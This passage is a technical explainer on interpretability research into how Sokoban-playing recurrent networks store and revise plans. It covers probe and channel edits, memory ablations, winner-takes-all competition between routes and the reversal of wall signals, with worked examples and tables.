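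The idea that an agent arrow in layer 3 comes too late also has a problem. Layer 3's output goes into layer 1 on the next tick, and from there into layer 2. The researchers renewed the edit at every tick, so the arrow had several chances to reach the supposed conflict check before the agent touched the box. Perhaps the arrow weakened on the way, or perhaps layer 2 computes the agent's route without relying on layer 3's output.

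The failure of the box edit in layer 2 is harder to explain. Box directions are easiest to read in that layer, so it doesn't lack the information, and box edits there succeeded in 72.7% of Box-Shortcut levels. But those edits also added NEVER vectors along the short route, whereas the Cutoff edit does nothing to suppress the push onto T.

That push may be unusually hard to displace. In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the encoder starts planned pushes next to boxes and next to targets, and that strong path segments inhibit weaker ones that conflict with them. A push that moves a box onto an adjacent target would therefore get support from both the box and the target. If the Cambridge network works the same way, its encoder renews the push onto T at every tick, and a sideways arrow in layer 2 may be too weak to replace it. Repeating the box edit in layer 2 with a NEVER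 vector at T would test this.

### How one arrow could change a different push

This leaves the success of the agent edit in layer 2, the best evidence for conflict checking. That success seems to have at least three other possible explanations.

The edit might work only by delaying the agent. Thinking steps are enough to solve most Cutoff levels, so anything that keeps the agent away from the box for a few moves could have the same effect. Random vectors partly control for this, as they should also confuse the agent and slow it down, but a trained vector might delay it more. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as a success if the agent solved the level, whatever it did first. Checking the agent's opening moves would help distinguish a changed plan from a delay. If it walks straight to the side of the box, its plan has probably changed already, but if it wanders first, the extra time may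 be why it solved the level.

Another possibility is that the vector makes T look like a bad place for a box. When a box is already in its final place on a target, the agent usually has no reason to step there again, so the correct agent label for that square is NEVER. A probe trained on many such squares may learn direction vectors that partly mean "no box will stay here". Adding one at T could cancel the push without the network comparing the agent's route with the box's. One test would be to add the vector for entering T from the left, a move that a wall makes impossible. If that worked equally well, the direction of the arrow would not matter, and the network would be responding to something cruder than a planned step into the corridor.

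The network might also resolve the conflict through the same competition between path segments. The new arrow could strengthen the route through the corridor until that route inhibits the push that would block it. This is arguably a very local form of conflict checking. It wouldn't require a separate computation to examine the finished plan, or have to happen in any one layer.

In the last two explanations, the agent edit still affects the plan, because writing in where the agent will walk changes where it pushes a box. The delay explanation is more damaging, because it implies that the edit only gave the agent time to find the solution in the usual way. Delay seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the agent edit was highly successful in layer 2 and much less so in layer 3, although a delay could conceivably differ between layers too. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence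 that the agent's walking and the box routes constrain each other, but much weaker evidence about where in the network this happens.

### A new order for the same boxes

If the agent edit did change the plan, the agent must have revised a push on a square that the edit never touched, because the push no longer fitted the rest of the plan. This is a larger change than in the shortcut levels, where the edit marked the start of a route and the agent continued it. An agent that only carried out arrows one by one would have had no reason to revise the push.

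The agent's goal stayed the same. In the made-up level, even the assignment is unchanged, since B still goes to T and C still goes to U, but they arrive in a different order and B takes a short detour. Before the edit, the agent was already trying to fill the targets and was about to fail, and the edit helped it succeed.

The Cutoff levels can't distinguish an agent that obeys an inserted step from one that uses it as a hint, because stepping into the corridor is part of the solution that the agent would have found with more time. The two kinds of agent would behave differently only if the inserted step were one that the agent had no reason to take.

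## Changing a single push on difficult levels

In the handmade levels, every inserted step belonged to some route that solved the level. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on FAR.AI's DRC(3,3), using the hard Boxoban levels. They changed the agent's planned direction at a single square and checked whether its action changed to match. They tried the alternative directions even when those made no sense, so many of the inserted steps must have been worse than what the agent was about to do.

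The games recorded for the probes left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. If the same recordings were used for the edits, the edits also had to displace a fairly settled plan, unlike those in the shortcut levels.

### The smallest change that rewrites a direction

Adding a probe's vector to the activations, as Bush and colleagues did, raises the score for a direction by a fixed amount, which may be too little or more than necessary. Taufeeque and colleagues chose the final score instead. Let *h* stand for all the activations at one square, *p* for the probe's weights for the desired direction, and α for the score that the direction should reach. The edited activations are

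*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *p* · *h*) / |*p*|².

For example, take a square with only two activations, *h* = (2.2, −0.4), and weights *p* = (3, 4). The score is *p* · *h* = 6.6 − 1.6 = 5, and |*p*|² = 9 + 16 = 25. To reach α = 30, the score must rise by 25, so the edit adds *p* multiplied by 25/25 = 1. The new activations are (5.2, 3.6), and the new score is 15.6 + 14.4 = 30.

This is the smallest edit that works. It moves the activations a distance of 5. Changing only one number would have required raising the first by 8.3 or the second by 6.25. Moving straight along *p* is the shortest way to raise the score, because movement at right angles to *p* doesn't change it.

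In this example the edit happens to equal *p* itself, so simply adding the vector would have done the same. With other starting scores the two methods differ:

| Score before the edit | Score after adding *p* | Score after the smallest edit | Multiple of *p* in the smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 20 | 45 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 60 | 35 | 0 |

The edit also sets the scores of the other four answers, including NEVER, to zero. Suppose the agent had planned a different direction, with weights *q* = (4, −3). Changing the score of *p* leaves the score of *q* at 10, because *q* is at right angles to *p*. Subtracting 0.4 times *q* then gives (3.6, 4.8), where *p* scores 30 and *q* scores 0. The weights of a real probe are not generally at right angles, so correcting one score changes the others, and the edit has to satisfy all five conditions together. The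 192 activations at each square are more than enough to do this.

After such an edit, with one score at 10 and four at 0, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the new direction 99.98%. Raising α further hardly changes the probe's output, but it moves the activations further from their normal values. Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the α with the largest effect and chose 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. Low values often failed to change the action, and high ones could make the agent act at random.

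Taufeeque and colleagues write that the hard levels required this more exact edit to show any effect, though they give no figures for the simpler one. Their edit also reaches more of the network, because it changes both the hidden state and the cell state in all three layers at once. The hidden state seems to matter more than the cell state in this network. In their later path-channel paper, they replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, and performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels.

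### Average and best-case success

| Direction edited | α | Average success (%) | Best-case success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 30 | 49.3 ± 2.0 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent | 10 | 7.1 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The average covers about 24,000 data points and the best case about 8,000. This three-to-one ratio fits how the best case was measured. At each point, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three directions other than the planned one, and counted a success if the agent followed at least one of them without causing an obvious deadlock.

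They introduced this measure because a fair test should not penalise an agent for avoiding a disastrous push. In this made-up level, the agent plans to push box B two squares right to target T:

```
#  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  B  .  T  #
#  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  #
#  #  #  #  #  #
```

Pushing B up would put it against the top wall, and pushing it left would put it against the left wall. Either push would make the level unsolvable, because B could never come off the wall and T is beside neither wall. Pushing B down is wasteful but harmless. An agent that accepts only the downward push scores one out of three on the average measure but full success on the best-case measure. An agent that accepts all three pushes also gets full success on the best-case measure, so that measure can't show whether an agent avoids deadlocks.

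The gap between the two columns doesn't show it either, because at least one of three attempts will succeed more often than a single attempt, whatever causes the failures. If each box edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87% of the time, slightly more than the observed 82.5%. The same calculation for agent edits gives about 20%, almost exactly the observed figure.

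The table also lacks a comparison with random vectors, which succeeded surprisingly often in the shortcut levels. An agent moving at random would match a requested direction about a quarter of the time, and at least one of three about 58% of the time. The agent edits did far worse, so they must mostly have left the agent following its original plan. Random movement would push a box in the requested direction less than a quarter of the time, since the agent also has to be on the correct side of the box. Disruption alone is therefore unlikely to explain an average success rate of 49.3%, though a random-vector test at α = 30 would be a better check.

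So the box result is good evidence that the network uses its planned pushes on difficult levels too. It is similar to the 80.6% success rate in the Box-Shortcut levels, but success in those levels required the agent to complete a longer route and solve the level. This test required only one matching action, whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Pushes that would cause a deadlock

Taufeeque and colleagues observed that box edits seemed to work only when the new push did not cause an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if its plan later required moving the box away from that wall. This suggests that the agent doesn't simply follow whatever arrow is on the box.

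However, they don't quantify it. The natural way to do so would be to sort the inserted pushes into safe and deadlocking ones and report a success rate for each. If the agent followed, say, 70% of the safe pushes and 5% of the deadlocking ones, the case would be clear. Neither of the published figures separates the two groups.

Some edits may have failed simply because they called for impossible pushes. A box can't move up or down if there is a wall directly above or below it. Unless the researchers excluded such pushes, the average includes them as failures.

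Even if the agent does follow fewer deadlocking pushes, it may not be predicting their consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was, so the activations at all the other squares still described the old plan. They suggest that this contradiction may have caused the network to malfunction. On this view, the old plan outweighed the new arrow, and the network never assessed the push.

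The two explanations are hard to separate, especially in the wall example, because the later steps that require the box to leave the wall are part of the old plan. A network that compares a push with those steps is checking for a kind of conflict, but it could do so without representing that boxes against walls are stuck.

The made-up level could be used to test why the agent resists a changed push. Pushing B up or down contradicts the plan to push it right and moves it one square off its planned row. If leftover arrows cause the resistance, the agent should resist both pushes about equally. If it recognises the deadlock, it should resist the upward push much more. Another test would be to write a complete, consistent route that ends in a deadlock, leaving no old arrows on the board that contradict it. An agent that still rejected this route would probably be responding to the deadlock.

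Any such protection probably has limits, because the Cambridge agent sealed the corridors in the Cutoff levels. Those deadlocks depend on a second box several squares away, whereas a deadlock against a wall depends only on the nearby squares and the position of the targets. In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues briefly mention heuristics that prevent deadlocks.

### After the edit stops

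Taufeeque and colleagues also report that once they stopped editing the agent's activations to insert a suboptimal plan, the agent "in most cases" formed a better plan and followed it. They don't give a percentage, or say how many levels they examined or how soon the new plan appeared.

The researchers do illustrate the point with small handmade levels. In an almost empty level, they used box-direction edits to guide the agent for the first four steps, and it followed them correctly. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent computed a shorter path for the box and abandoned the path they had set.

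An edit's effect lasted longer in a level where the agent had two equally good paths. Without an edit, the agent went right for three steps, returned to its starting point and then went left. When, on the first step, the researchers wrote in the arrows for the right-hand path, the agent followed it to the end. When they wrote in the left-hand path, it went left without the detour. The right-hand edit seems to have affected more than the first move, because the unedited agent also began by going right but then turned back.

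These examples suggest that an inserted plan survives if it is as good as the alternatives and disappears if it is worse. That would be a sign that the network evaluates its plans. But there are only a few examples, and they differ in other ways, since one used agent arrows on the first step and the other used box arrows for four steps.

The return to a better plan shows that the edit didn't last, but not that the network compared the edited plan with another. Even a network without memory would return to the better plan, since it can't keep an edited one. In the DRC, the old plan could also have remained in the unedited squares and then replaced the edit.

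The old plan doesn't always include every push the agent needs, though. Suppose that, in the made-up level above, the agent pushes B down one square and the edit then stops. The old plan has no push for B from its new square. The agent could return to the old plan by walking round, pushing B back up and then pushing it right twice, which takes nine moves. Or it could push B right twice along its new row and then up to T, which takes seven. An agent that chose the seven-move solution would have worked out a new route, whereas one that chose the nine-move solution might just be going back to the old one. Counting these choices over many levels would quantify the observation and show how often the agent works out a new route.

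### Why agent arrows had so little effect

The 7.1% average for agent-direction edits is puzzling because edits on the Agent-Shortcut levels succeeded at least 90% of the time. Differences between the two experiments explain at least part of the gap.

The agent edits on hard levels changed only one square, and the other squares still represented the agent's own path. The Agent-Shortcut edits also wrote a direction at just one square, but they added NEVER marks along the whole short route, and far fewer succeeded without those marks. The hard-level edit set the NEVER score to zero at the square where it wrote the new direction, but it did not discourage the agent from following the rest of its old path.

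The handmade levels also offered a useful second route. On a hard level, an arbitrary step may lead into a dead end or away from the box that needs pushing next, so an agent that keeps replanning has little reason to take it.

The box plan often determines the agent's step. If the plan is to push a box right and the agent is standing to the left of the box, the agent has to move right. In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels for agent movement copy the planned pushes, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand, and add the walking between boxes. They attributed the weak effect of these channels to not having filtered out steps on which the agent was pushing a box.

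Such steps would have to be very common to fully explain why the probe edits were weak. If half of the tested steps were pushes and every edit on those steps failed, the success rate on the remaining steps would still be only about 14%.

Part of the problem may be the probe. It is trained to predict, so it can put weight on activations that correlate with the agent's planned movement but don't cause it, and editing those activations has no effect. In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues use this to explain why probe edits did worse than direct edits to the channels, which reached 53.2% for agent movement.

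The choice of label may matter too, since FAR.AI's agent probe predicts the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the Cambridge probe predicts the direction in which it enters. Bush and colleagues tried both labels on their own network and could read the direction of entry moderately better. The direction of exit may therefore be a less natural part of the plan and less effective to edit.

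But an agent-direction edit worked on the same FAR.AI network in the level with two equal paths, so neither the network nor the probe can be the whole explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. This fits both results, because an agent arrow can settle a choice that the box plan leaves open but has little influence when the box plan already requires a particular step.

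### A smaller DRC and a network without memory

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for plans in two other networks, DRC(1,1) and a ResNet. DRC(1,1) has one recurrent layer, which runs once per move. The ResNet has nine blocks of layers and no memory between moves. It has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3), but solves fewer medium levels.

For DRC(1,1), the box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels according to the text, but 60% according to a figure caption. It predicted pushes in the near future well and distant ones less well. The decoded plan became longer and more accurate during thinking steps, and these steps removed more than 60% of the circles the agent walked early in a level. So even a single layer running once per move can apparently build a plan over several moves, although it doesn't plan as far ahead.

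The ResNet probe reached 84.5% on medium levels when it read all the blocks together, and it predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The best single-layer probe reached only 63.9%, which suggests that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The plan improved through the early and middle layers but not from one move to the next, as expected if the network starts planning again at every move.

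Both results come from reading the plan, without editing it. Taufeeque and colleagues say their finding of a causally represented plan holds for both networks, but their appendix reports no edits to either, so it supports only the prediction half of their definition. Bush and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by editing their own ResNet and DRCs of other shapes, but they used only the handmade shortcut levels, where the longer route still led to a solution.

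## Editing the channels that store the route

A probe edit changes every activation that the probe gives weight to, whether or not the network uses that activation to choose moves. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that many individual channels of the hidden state in FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) are maps of planned moves. Anyone who knows what each of these channels represents can read the plan without a probe and change it by editing only those channels.

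In their 2024 paper, which hinted at this, Taufeeque and colleagues found four channels in the top layer that matched the agent's next action about as well as trained probes did. The channels had F1 scores of 85.1% for moves to the left and 91.7% for moves to the right, compared with 85.0% and 92.2% for the probes. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into more readable features, scored 5.9 points lower than the channels on average.

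### What the channels hold

The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of the three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | What a channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | squares off which a box will be pushed in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | squares that the agent will leave in one direction | 10 |
| Combined | planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
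| Next action, agent's square | the agent's next move, marked where it stands | 4 |
| Next action, whole board | the same move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Entity | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | unclear | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. In the made-up level below, the agent starts at S and has to push the box (B) down twice and right twice to the target (T).

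```
.  S  .  .
.  B  .  .
p  a  .  .
q  b  c  T
```

The agent pushes the box down to a and then to b, which leaves the agent itself at a. It walks left to p and down to q, then pushes the box right to c and on to T. Before the first move, the path channels should be active on these squares:

| Channel | Active at |
|---|---|
| Box down | B, a |
| Box right | b, c |
| Agent down | S, B, p |
| Agent left | a |
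| Agent right | q, b |

Most of the agent's arrows are copies of the box's arrows, moved by one square. Moving the box-down arrows up gives S and B, where the agent stands when it makes those pushes. Moving the box-right arrows left gives q and b. Only the steps from a to p and from p to q, which the agent walks between the pushes, are new.

In most box channels, the activation for a square appears one square away from it, and in some, a strongly negative activation marks a planned push. The researchers found the shifts by trying offsets of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the one that fitted best.

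Taufeeque and colleagues also checked their labels by predicting each channel's activations from 17 simple features, five describing the current board and twelve describing future moves. The predictions' correlation with the real activations averaged 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels and 48% for combined ones. With only the five current-board features, the correlation for box channels fell to 21%, so those channels clearly contain information about future moves. The evidence for the combined channels is weaker, because the unlabelled channels reached 40%. One combined channel grows steadily more active on the outer walls as a level goes on, as if it encoded elapsed time. Which channels count as path channels is therefore partly a matter of judgement. However, the researchers regard the correlations as lower bounds, because the features can't capture rejected routes or gradual changes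 in strength.

### Removing the memory of the plan

To find out which channels carry the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the older memory from one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network would have produced from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The group then held only what the network could compute in a single step.

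| Channels without older memory | Fall in solve rate | Approximate solve rate left |
|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% | 45% |

In the last column, the falls are taken to be relative to the network's normal 76.6% on medium levels. This seems right, because the researchers describe a network that solves no levels as having fallen by 100%.

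The random subset is an important control because the path channels might otherwise seem more important just because there are more of them. Losing the memory in path channels did about four times as much damage as losing it in an equal number of other channels.

The other 37 channels also matter, but much less. Many hold information that the network can recompute from the current board, such as where the targets are. The researchers suspect that some of the unlabelled channels act as heuristics that the network uses mainly on harder levels.

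The network still solved about a third of the levels without any older memory of its path. This is unsurprising, since FAR.AI's ResNet solves 59.4% of medium levels with no memory. A DRC that has lost its plan can start a new one at every step, and three ticks may be enough if the level is easy.

This experiment complements the edits by showing that the network depends on the information stored in the path channels. It does not show that the network would follow different information written there.

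### Why the highest scores say least about plans

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels on 10,000 transitions (single steps of play). They multiplied a channel's activations by one constant and added another, using the channel's label to choose a change that should make the agent take a different action. An edit counted as successful if the agent took any of the alternative actions, as in the best-case measure for probes.

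| What they edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The next-action channels score highest, but they are the least informative about planning. In the level above, the agent-down channels start with arrows at S, B and p, and the network has to pick out the arrow at S because only that one matters for the next move. On the first tick, a channel in the top layer marks the agent's square, which boosts the next-action channels there. By the second tick, the next-action channel for "down" is strongly active at S. Max-pooling, which takes the highest value anywhere on the board, then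 copies the signal to every square, and the output head reads it after the third tick.

Editing these channels replaces the move after the network has finished choosing it. Any network that plays a game has activations just before its output that determine the move, whether or not it plans. A score near 100% confirms that Taufeeque and colleagues have correctly identified these activations, but a network that only reacted to the current board could score just as well.

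The box-movement result is more interesting because those channels also store pushes that are many steps away. But the score depends only on the agent's next action, so rewriting the arrow at B tests whether the network uses that arrow now, not whether it would follow a rewritten arrow at c five moves later.

Editing the agent channels as well as the box channels raised the agent-movement score by only 1.8 points, which is within the margins of error. This fits the idea that the agent's walking mostly follows from the box plan. However, the score also counts steps where the agent is pushing a box, and the agent channels have no effect on those moves.

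Those steps make the 53.2% hard to interpret. It is slightly below the 58% that random movement would reach, so the edits may only have disrupted the agent. But if 40% of the steps were pushes and every agent edit failed on those, the edits must have worked on about 89% of the remaining steps. Reporting walking steps separately, alongside results for edits to randomly chosen channels, would show whether the edits mostly steered the agent or mostly disrupted it.

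### Do probes find the wrong representation?

For agent moves, the scores give some support to the researchers' claim that probes pick up activations that predict moves without causing them. The success rate of the channel edits was 32.5 points higher, a gap far outside the margins of error. Pushing steps can't explain the gap if they were equally common in both experiments.

The claim has little support for box moves. The margins give overlapping ranges of 84.2 to 88.4% for channels and 80.0 to 85.0% for the probe. The methods could still differ, since the 3.8-point difference would be slightly larger than chance usually produces if the samples were independent. But the path-channel paper uses medium levels by default, whereas the probe scores come from hard ones, and that alone could explain such a small difference. The 2024 paper itself described the box-direction probe as strongly causal.

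The size of the edits is another confounder. Unlike the probe edits, the channel edits did not have to be as small as possible, so they may have worked better partly because they changed the activations more. Plotting success against the size of the change for both methods would make the comparison fairer.

The probe may also have failed on agent moves because it finds only part of the right representation. The network has several channels for most directions, and a probe doesn't need all of them to make good predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero, which favors probes that use a few channels and leave out the duplicates. An edit through such a probe would change only those few channels, and the duplicates would still encode the old direction.

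The shifts between channels and the board could make this worse. The probe reads and edits the activations at a single position in the grid, but many channels store the arrow for that square at a neighbouring position, so the probe edit would miss them. Bush and colleagues found that reading a 3×3 patch hardly improved their own probe. Even if the Cambridge network has similar shifts, this is weak evidence against the explanation, because a few unshifted channels can be enough to predict a push but too few to change it.

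An earlier version of the path-channel paper described the probes as combining information from these same channels. That description fits this milder reading better than the claim that the probes found something non-causal. One could test this reading by keeping only the probe weights on path channels and repeating the edit. If the score for agent moves rose towards 53%, much of the original edit must have changed activations that don't matter. If the score stayed near 21%, the missing duplicates and shifted channels would be the more likely cause.

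### Storing a second push over the same square

An arrow map has trouble when two boxes have to leave the same square in different directions. If a red box has to go right through square X and a blue box later has to go down from it, the map needs two arrows on X, and the network has to use them in the correct order.

FAR.AI's network has separate channels for the near and the distant future. Short-term channels mostly cover the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps about ten to fifty ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues mark 7 of the 20 box channels as long-term, with at least one for each direction, but only 1 of the 10 agent channels. The network therefore seems to store distant pushes much more thoroughly than distant walking.

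They measured how well the channels predict moves by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a square where the move will happen has a higher activation than one where it won't. The short-term box channels score above 95% for the next ten steps, and the long-term ones approach that level for later pushes. These scores aren't directly comparable to the probes' F1 scores, which are lower but measure something harder. If two of the 64 squares have a planned downward push, about three of the other 62 can still be more active than a typical correct one at an AUC of 95%.

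In the example, the arrow to the right at X is in a short-term channel, and the arrow down is in a long-term one. The long-term channel keeps sending its signal towards the short-term channel for "down", but the active arrow to the right blocks it through the gate *i* in the LSTM formula given earlier. This gate sets how much new content the layer writes into its memory. It turns its total input *s* into a number between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

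Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the long-term arrow adds 2 to the gate's input and the arrow to the right subtracts 6. The total is −4, so the gate lets through about 2% of the new content. Once red has gone through X, the arrow to the right disappears. The total rises to 2, the gate lets through about 88%, and "down" appears in the short-term channel, ready for blue.

The board triggers the release. When the agent makes a push, the encoder detects the new positions and sends the path channels a signal with the opposite sign to the plan's, which erases the arrow just used. Erasing red's arrow is enough to release blue's push, so the network doesn't have to count down to it.

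The evidence for this mechanism comes from averages over many squares with two pushes in different directions. In these averages, the long-term activation fades and the short-term one rises after the first push, except that the long-term activation for "up" doesn't fall in the same way. It is also unclear how the network would order three different pushes off one square, since the long-term channels don't compete with each other as the short-term ones do.

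Editing blue's push before red has passed raises a problem that the earlier experiments avoided. The box-direction label describes only the *next* push off a square, so the correct label for X is "right" until red has gone. A probe trained on these labels cannot represent the later push down. Using it to write "down" at X would target red's push and might send the wrong box down.

An edit that changes blue's push but not red's has to go into the long-term channels at X. It then has to last until red has passed, while the network keeps updating the plan around it. If red never gets to X, perhaps because of another edit, the new arrow might never reach the short-term channel. The published scores don't cover such cases, because they measure only the next action. A direct test would be to write a harmless alternative into the long-term channels at X, stop editing, and see which way blue goes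 many moves later.

### Hidden state or cell state

The effect of an edit depends on where it is made as well as on its content. Averaging the hidden state left this network unable to solve any levels, while averaging the old cell state did much less damage. Averaging the gate *f* had even less effect, reducing the solve rate by only 2.7%. Most of the network's memory therefore passes through the filters applied to the previous hidden state.

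The total failure probably overstates how much the network depends on memory, though. An average of the hidden state over many positions doesn't correspond to any real position, so some of the damage must come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state. Erasing the older memory in all 59 path channels still left the network able to solve about a third of the levels, because it could have produced the replacement values itself.

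The result can also be reconciled with the Cambridge experiments, in which vectors added only to the cell state redirected the agent in most shortcut levels. The two networks may differ, but the findings are compatible even within one network. The layer computes its new hidden state from its new cell state, which includes a share *f* of the old one, so an added vector can reach the hidden state within a tick. The averaging experiment shows that the network can mostly do without the old contents of the cell state, but it doesn't show that the network would ignore something new written there.

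A vector in the cell state weakens wherever *f* is small. An edit to the hidden state reaches the filters directly, but the layer recomputes the hidden state every tick, so the edit survives only if the filters write it back. They seem likely to do so for an arrow that fits the surrounding plan, and less likely for one that contradicts it.

### Four more training seeds

All of these edits and ablations were done on a single trained network. In the first version of the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues were fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban in this way would work similarly, but they had examined only one. For the ICLR version, they examined the channel labels and the filters connecting the channels in four more networks, each trained from different random starting weights, but did not repeat the ablations or edits.

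The extra seeds help show whether this way of storing a plan was an accident of one training run, but not whether removing or changing the plan has the same effect in another network. The scores could well differ even if the channels look alike, because a network with more copies of each arrow would be harder to redirect by changing any one copy.

To repeat the edits on a network trained from another seed, researchers would first have to work out which channels represent which directions, because training can put "box down" in a different channel each time. FAR.AI has published trained networks and probes in a repository called *Trained learned planners*, so other groups can at least check the results for the main network without training their own.

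## Editing how routes compete and how obstacles cancel them

The edits so far changed arrows in the network's plan. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how FAR.AI's network produces those arrows, then interfered with that process. They cut connections, gave one route a head start and reversed the signal from a wall. The results help explain why some inserted plans last while others vanish, and they bear on whether the network searches for a plan or just builds one up gradually.

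### Growing a route from both ends

In this made-up level, box B has two equally short routes to target T, each five pushes long:

```
.  .  .  .  .  #
.  B  a  b  c  #
.  d  #  #  e  #
.  f  g  h  T  #
#  #  #  #  #  #
```

The network starts a route as separate segments. The encoder puts arrows on a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. Here it would draw two segments from the box, "right" along B, a and b and "down" along B and d. It would also draw two segments into the target, "right" along f, g and h and "down" along c and e.

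On larger boards the segments don't meet at first, and filters in the recurrent layers extend them. One set copies an arrow to the next square in the direction of travel, and another copies it to the square behind, so a route can grow forwards from a box and backwards from a target at the same time. Other filters make turns, for example by starting a "down" segment where a "right" segment ends. The straight filters have larger weights than the turning ones, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. The encoder and the channels that mark targets subtract activation at targets, walls and the squares next to boxes, which stops the segment from continuing.

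Because several layers hold copies of the arrows, a segment can grow by more than one square per tick. On a 20×20 level, segments reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within about four ticks. (The paper's text gives this as four steps, but the plot it refers to shows the fourth tick.)

### Cutting the connections between two directions

In the level above, both routes are complete almost immediately, and they conflict only at B, where one arrow points right and another points down. The network settles such conflicts by a winner-takes-all mechanism that involves the short-term box channels but not the long-term ones. At each square, every short-term box channel subtracts from the channels for the other directions, so a small lead grows until only one arrow remains.

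In this made-up example, each update multiplies each arrow's strength by 1.5, subtracts the other arrow's strength, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last two columns leave out the subtraction.

| Update | Down | Right | Down, no subtraction | Right, no subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
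| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the two routes started with similar strengths, and the slightly stronger one eliminated the other during the next two steps. When the researchers set the weights connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

This edit changed the network's weights, so it lasted as long as the network ran. It is good evidence that these connections select between the two routes, though it comes from a single level. The connections between directions also include the turning filters, so cutting all of them would presumably stop routes from turning. This effect would not show up in a level like the one above, where the encoder's straight segments already meet at the corners. The result also concerns the plan, not the agent's behaviour. With two arrows left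 on the box, the agent might hesitate or push in either direction.

In another level with two equal routes, the "down" route won because a fixed bias in the weights makes "down" reinforce itself slightly more strongly than "right" does.

### A longer route with a head start

This mechanism does not measure a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network takes short routes only because it finishes them first. If a segment grows by one square at each end per update, a 7-square route is complete after about four updates, and it has already won by the time a 13-square route is complete, after about seven.

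To test this, the researchers built a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They set the network's starting hidden state to contain all but two squares of each route. Both routes reached the target, but the left one arrived with more activation because the strong straight-line filters had completed it. The network kept the 13-square route and erased the 7-square one. When the researchers left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the right-hand route won.

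The longer route needs at least six more pushes, so it loses at least 0.6 more points to step penalties. An agent that compared the finished routes by expected reward should have chosen the shorter one both times. The experiment used only one level, though, and the longer route had the advantage of a straight finish. Giving both routes equally straight finishes would show whether total length has any influence.

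This may also explain why some of the earlier edits lasted. In the Box-Shortcut levels, Bush and colleagues suppressed the short route while the network completed the long one. If the Cambridge network works in the same way, the finished long route would then have suppressed the short one by itself, and the repeated NEVER vectors may have been unnecessary after the first few steps. By contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues inserted one arrow at a time to guide a box across a nearly empty level. The inserted path was never a complete route to the target, so it could do little to suppress a better route once the editing stopped.

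### Reversing the signal from a wall

When a growing segment runs into a dead end, the network removes the segment using the same filters that extend routes. These filters copy the wall's negative value back along the segment, just as they would copy an arrow.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 level. The network's output head only accepts 10×10 boards, so for larger boards they replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the top layer. The probe's output matches the original head's on 77.9% of moves in medium levels.

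In the 20×20 level, one segment grows from the box and another grows backwards from the target. At a junction the researchers call D1, the backward segment can continue straight up or turn left. The box would travel this route in the opposite direction, so the upward branch is in the box-down channels and the left branch is in the box-right channels. The straight filters are stronger, so the upward branch wins. It continues to a wall at D2, turns there into a box-right channel, and hits another wall at D3.

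At D3 the output gate *o* is strongly negative, so the hidden state becomes negative too. The negative value travels from D3 back towards D2 and weakens the "down" arrows leading to D1. Once these are weak enough, the "right" arrow at D1 can grow. The new branch then meets the segment coming from the box, completing the route. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows the failed branch at step 5 and the working route at step 9, so the correction took no more than about twelve ticks.

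The researchers then reran the level but replaced the negative values at the walls near D3 with positive ones of the same size. The failed branch remained. At step 9, the network's plan went through the wall and did not include the valid detour.

So the network did not find the detour when it lost the signal from the wall, even though the encoder still supplied the correct board on every tick. But an edit from −0.8 to +0.8, for example, both removes a signal that the route is blocked and writes an arrow onto the wall. The network might have planned through the wall mainly because of that arrow. Setting the value to zero would separate the two effects.

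#### The test on 512 levels

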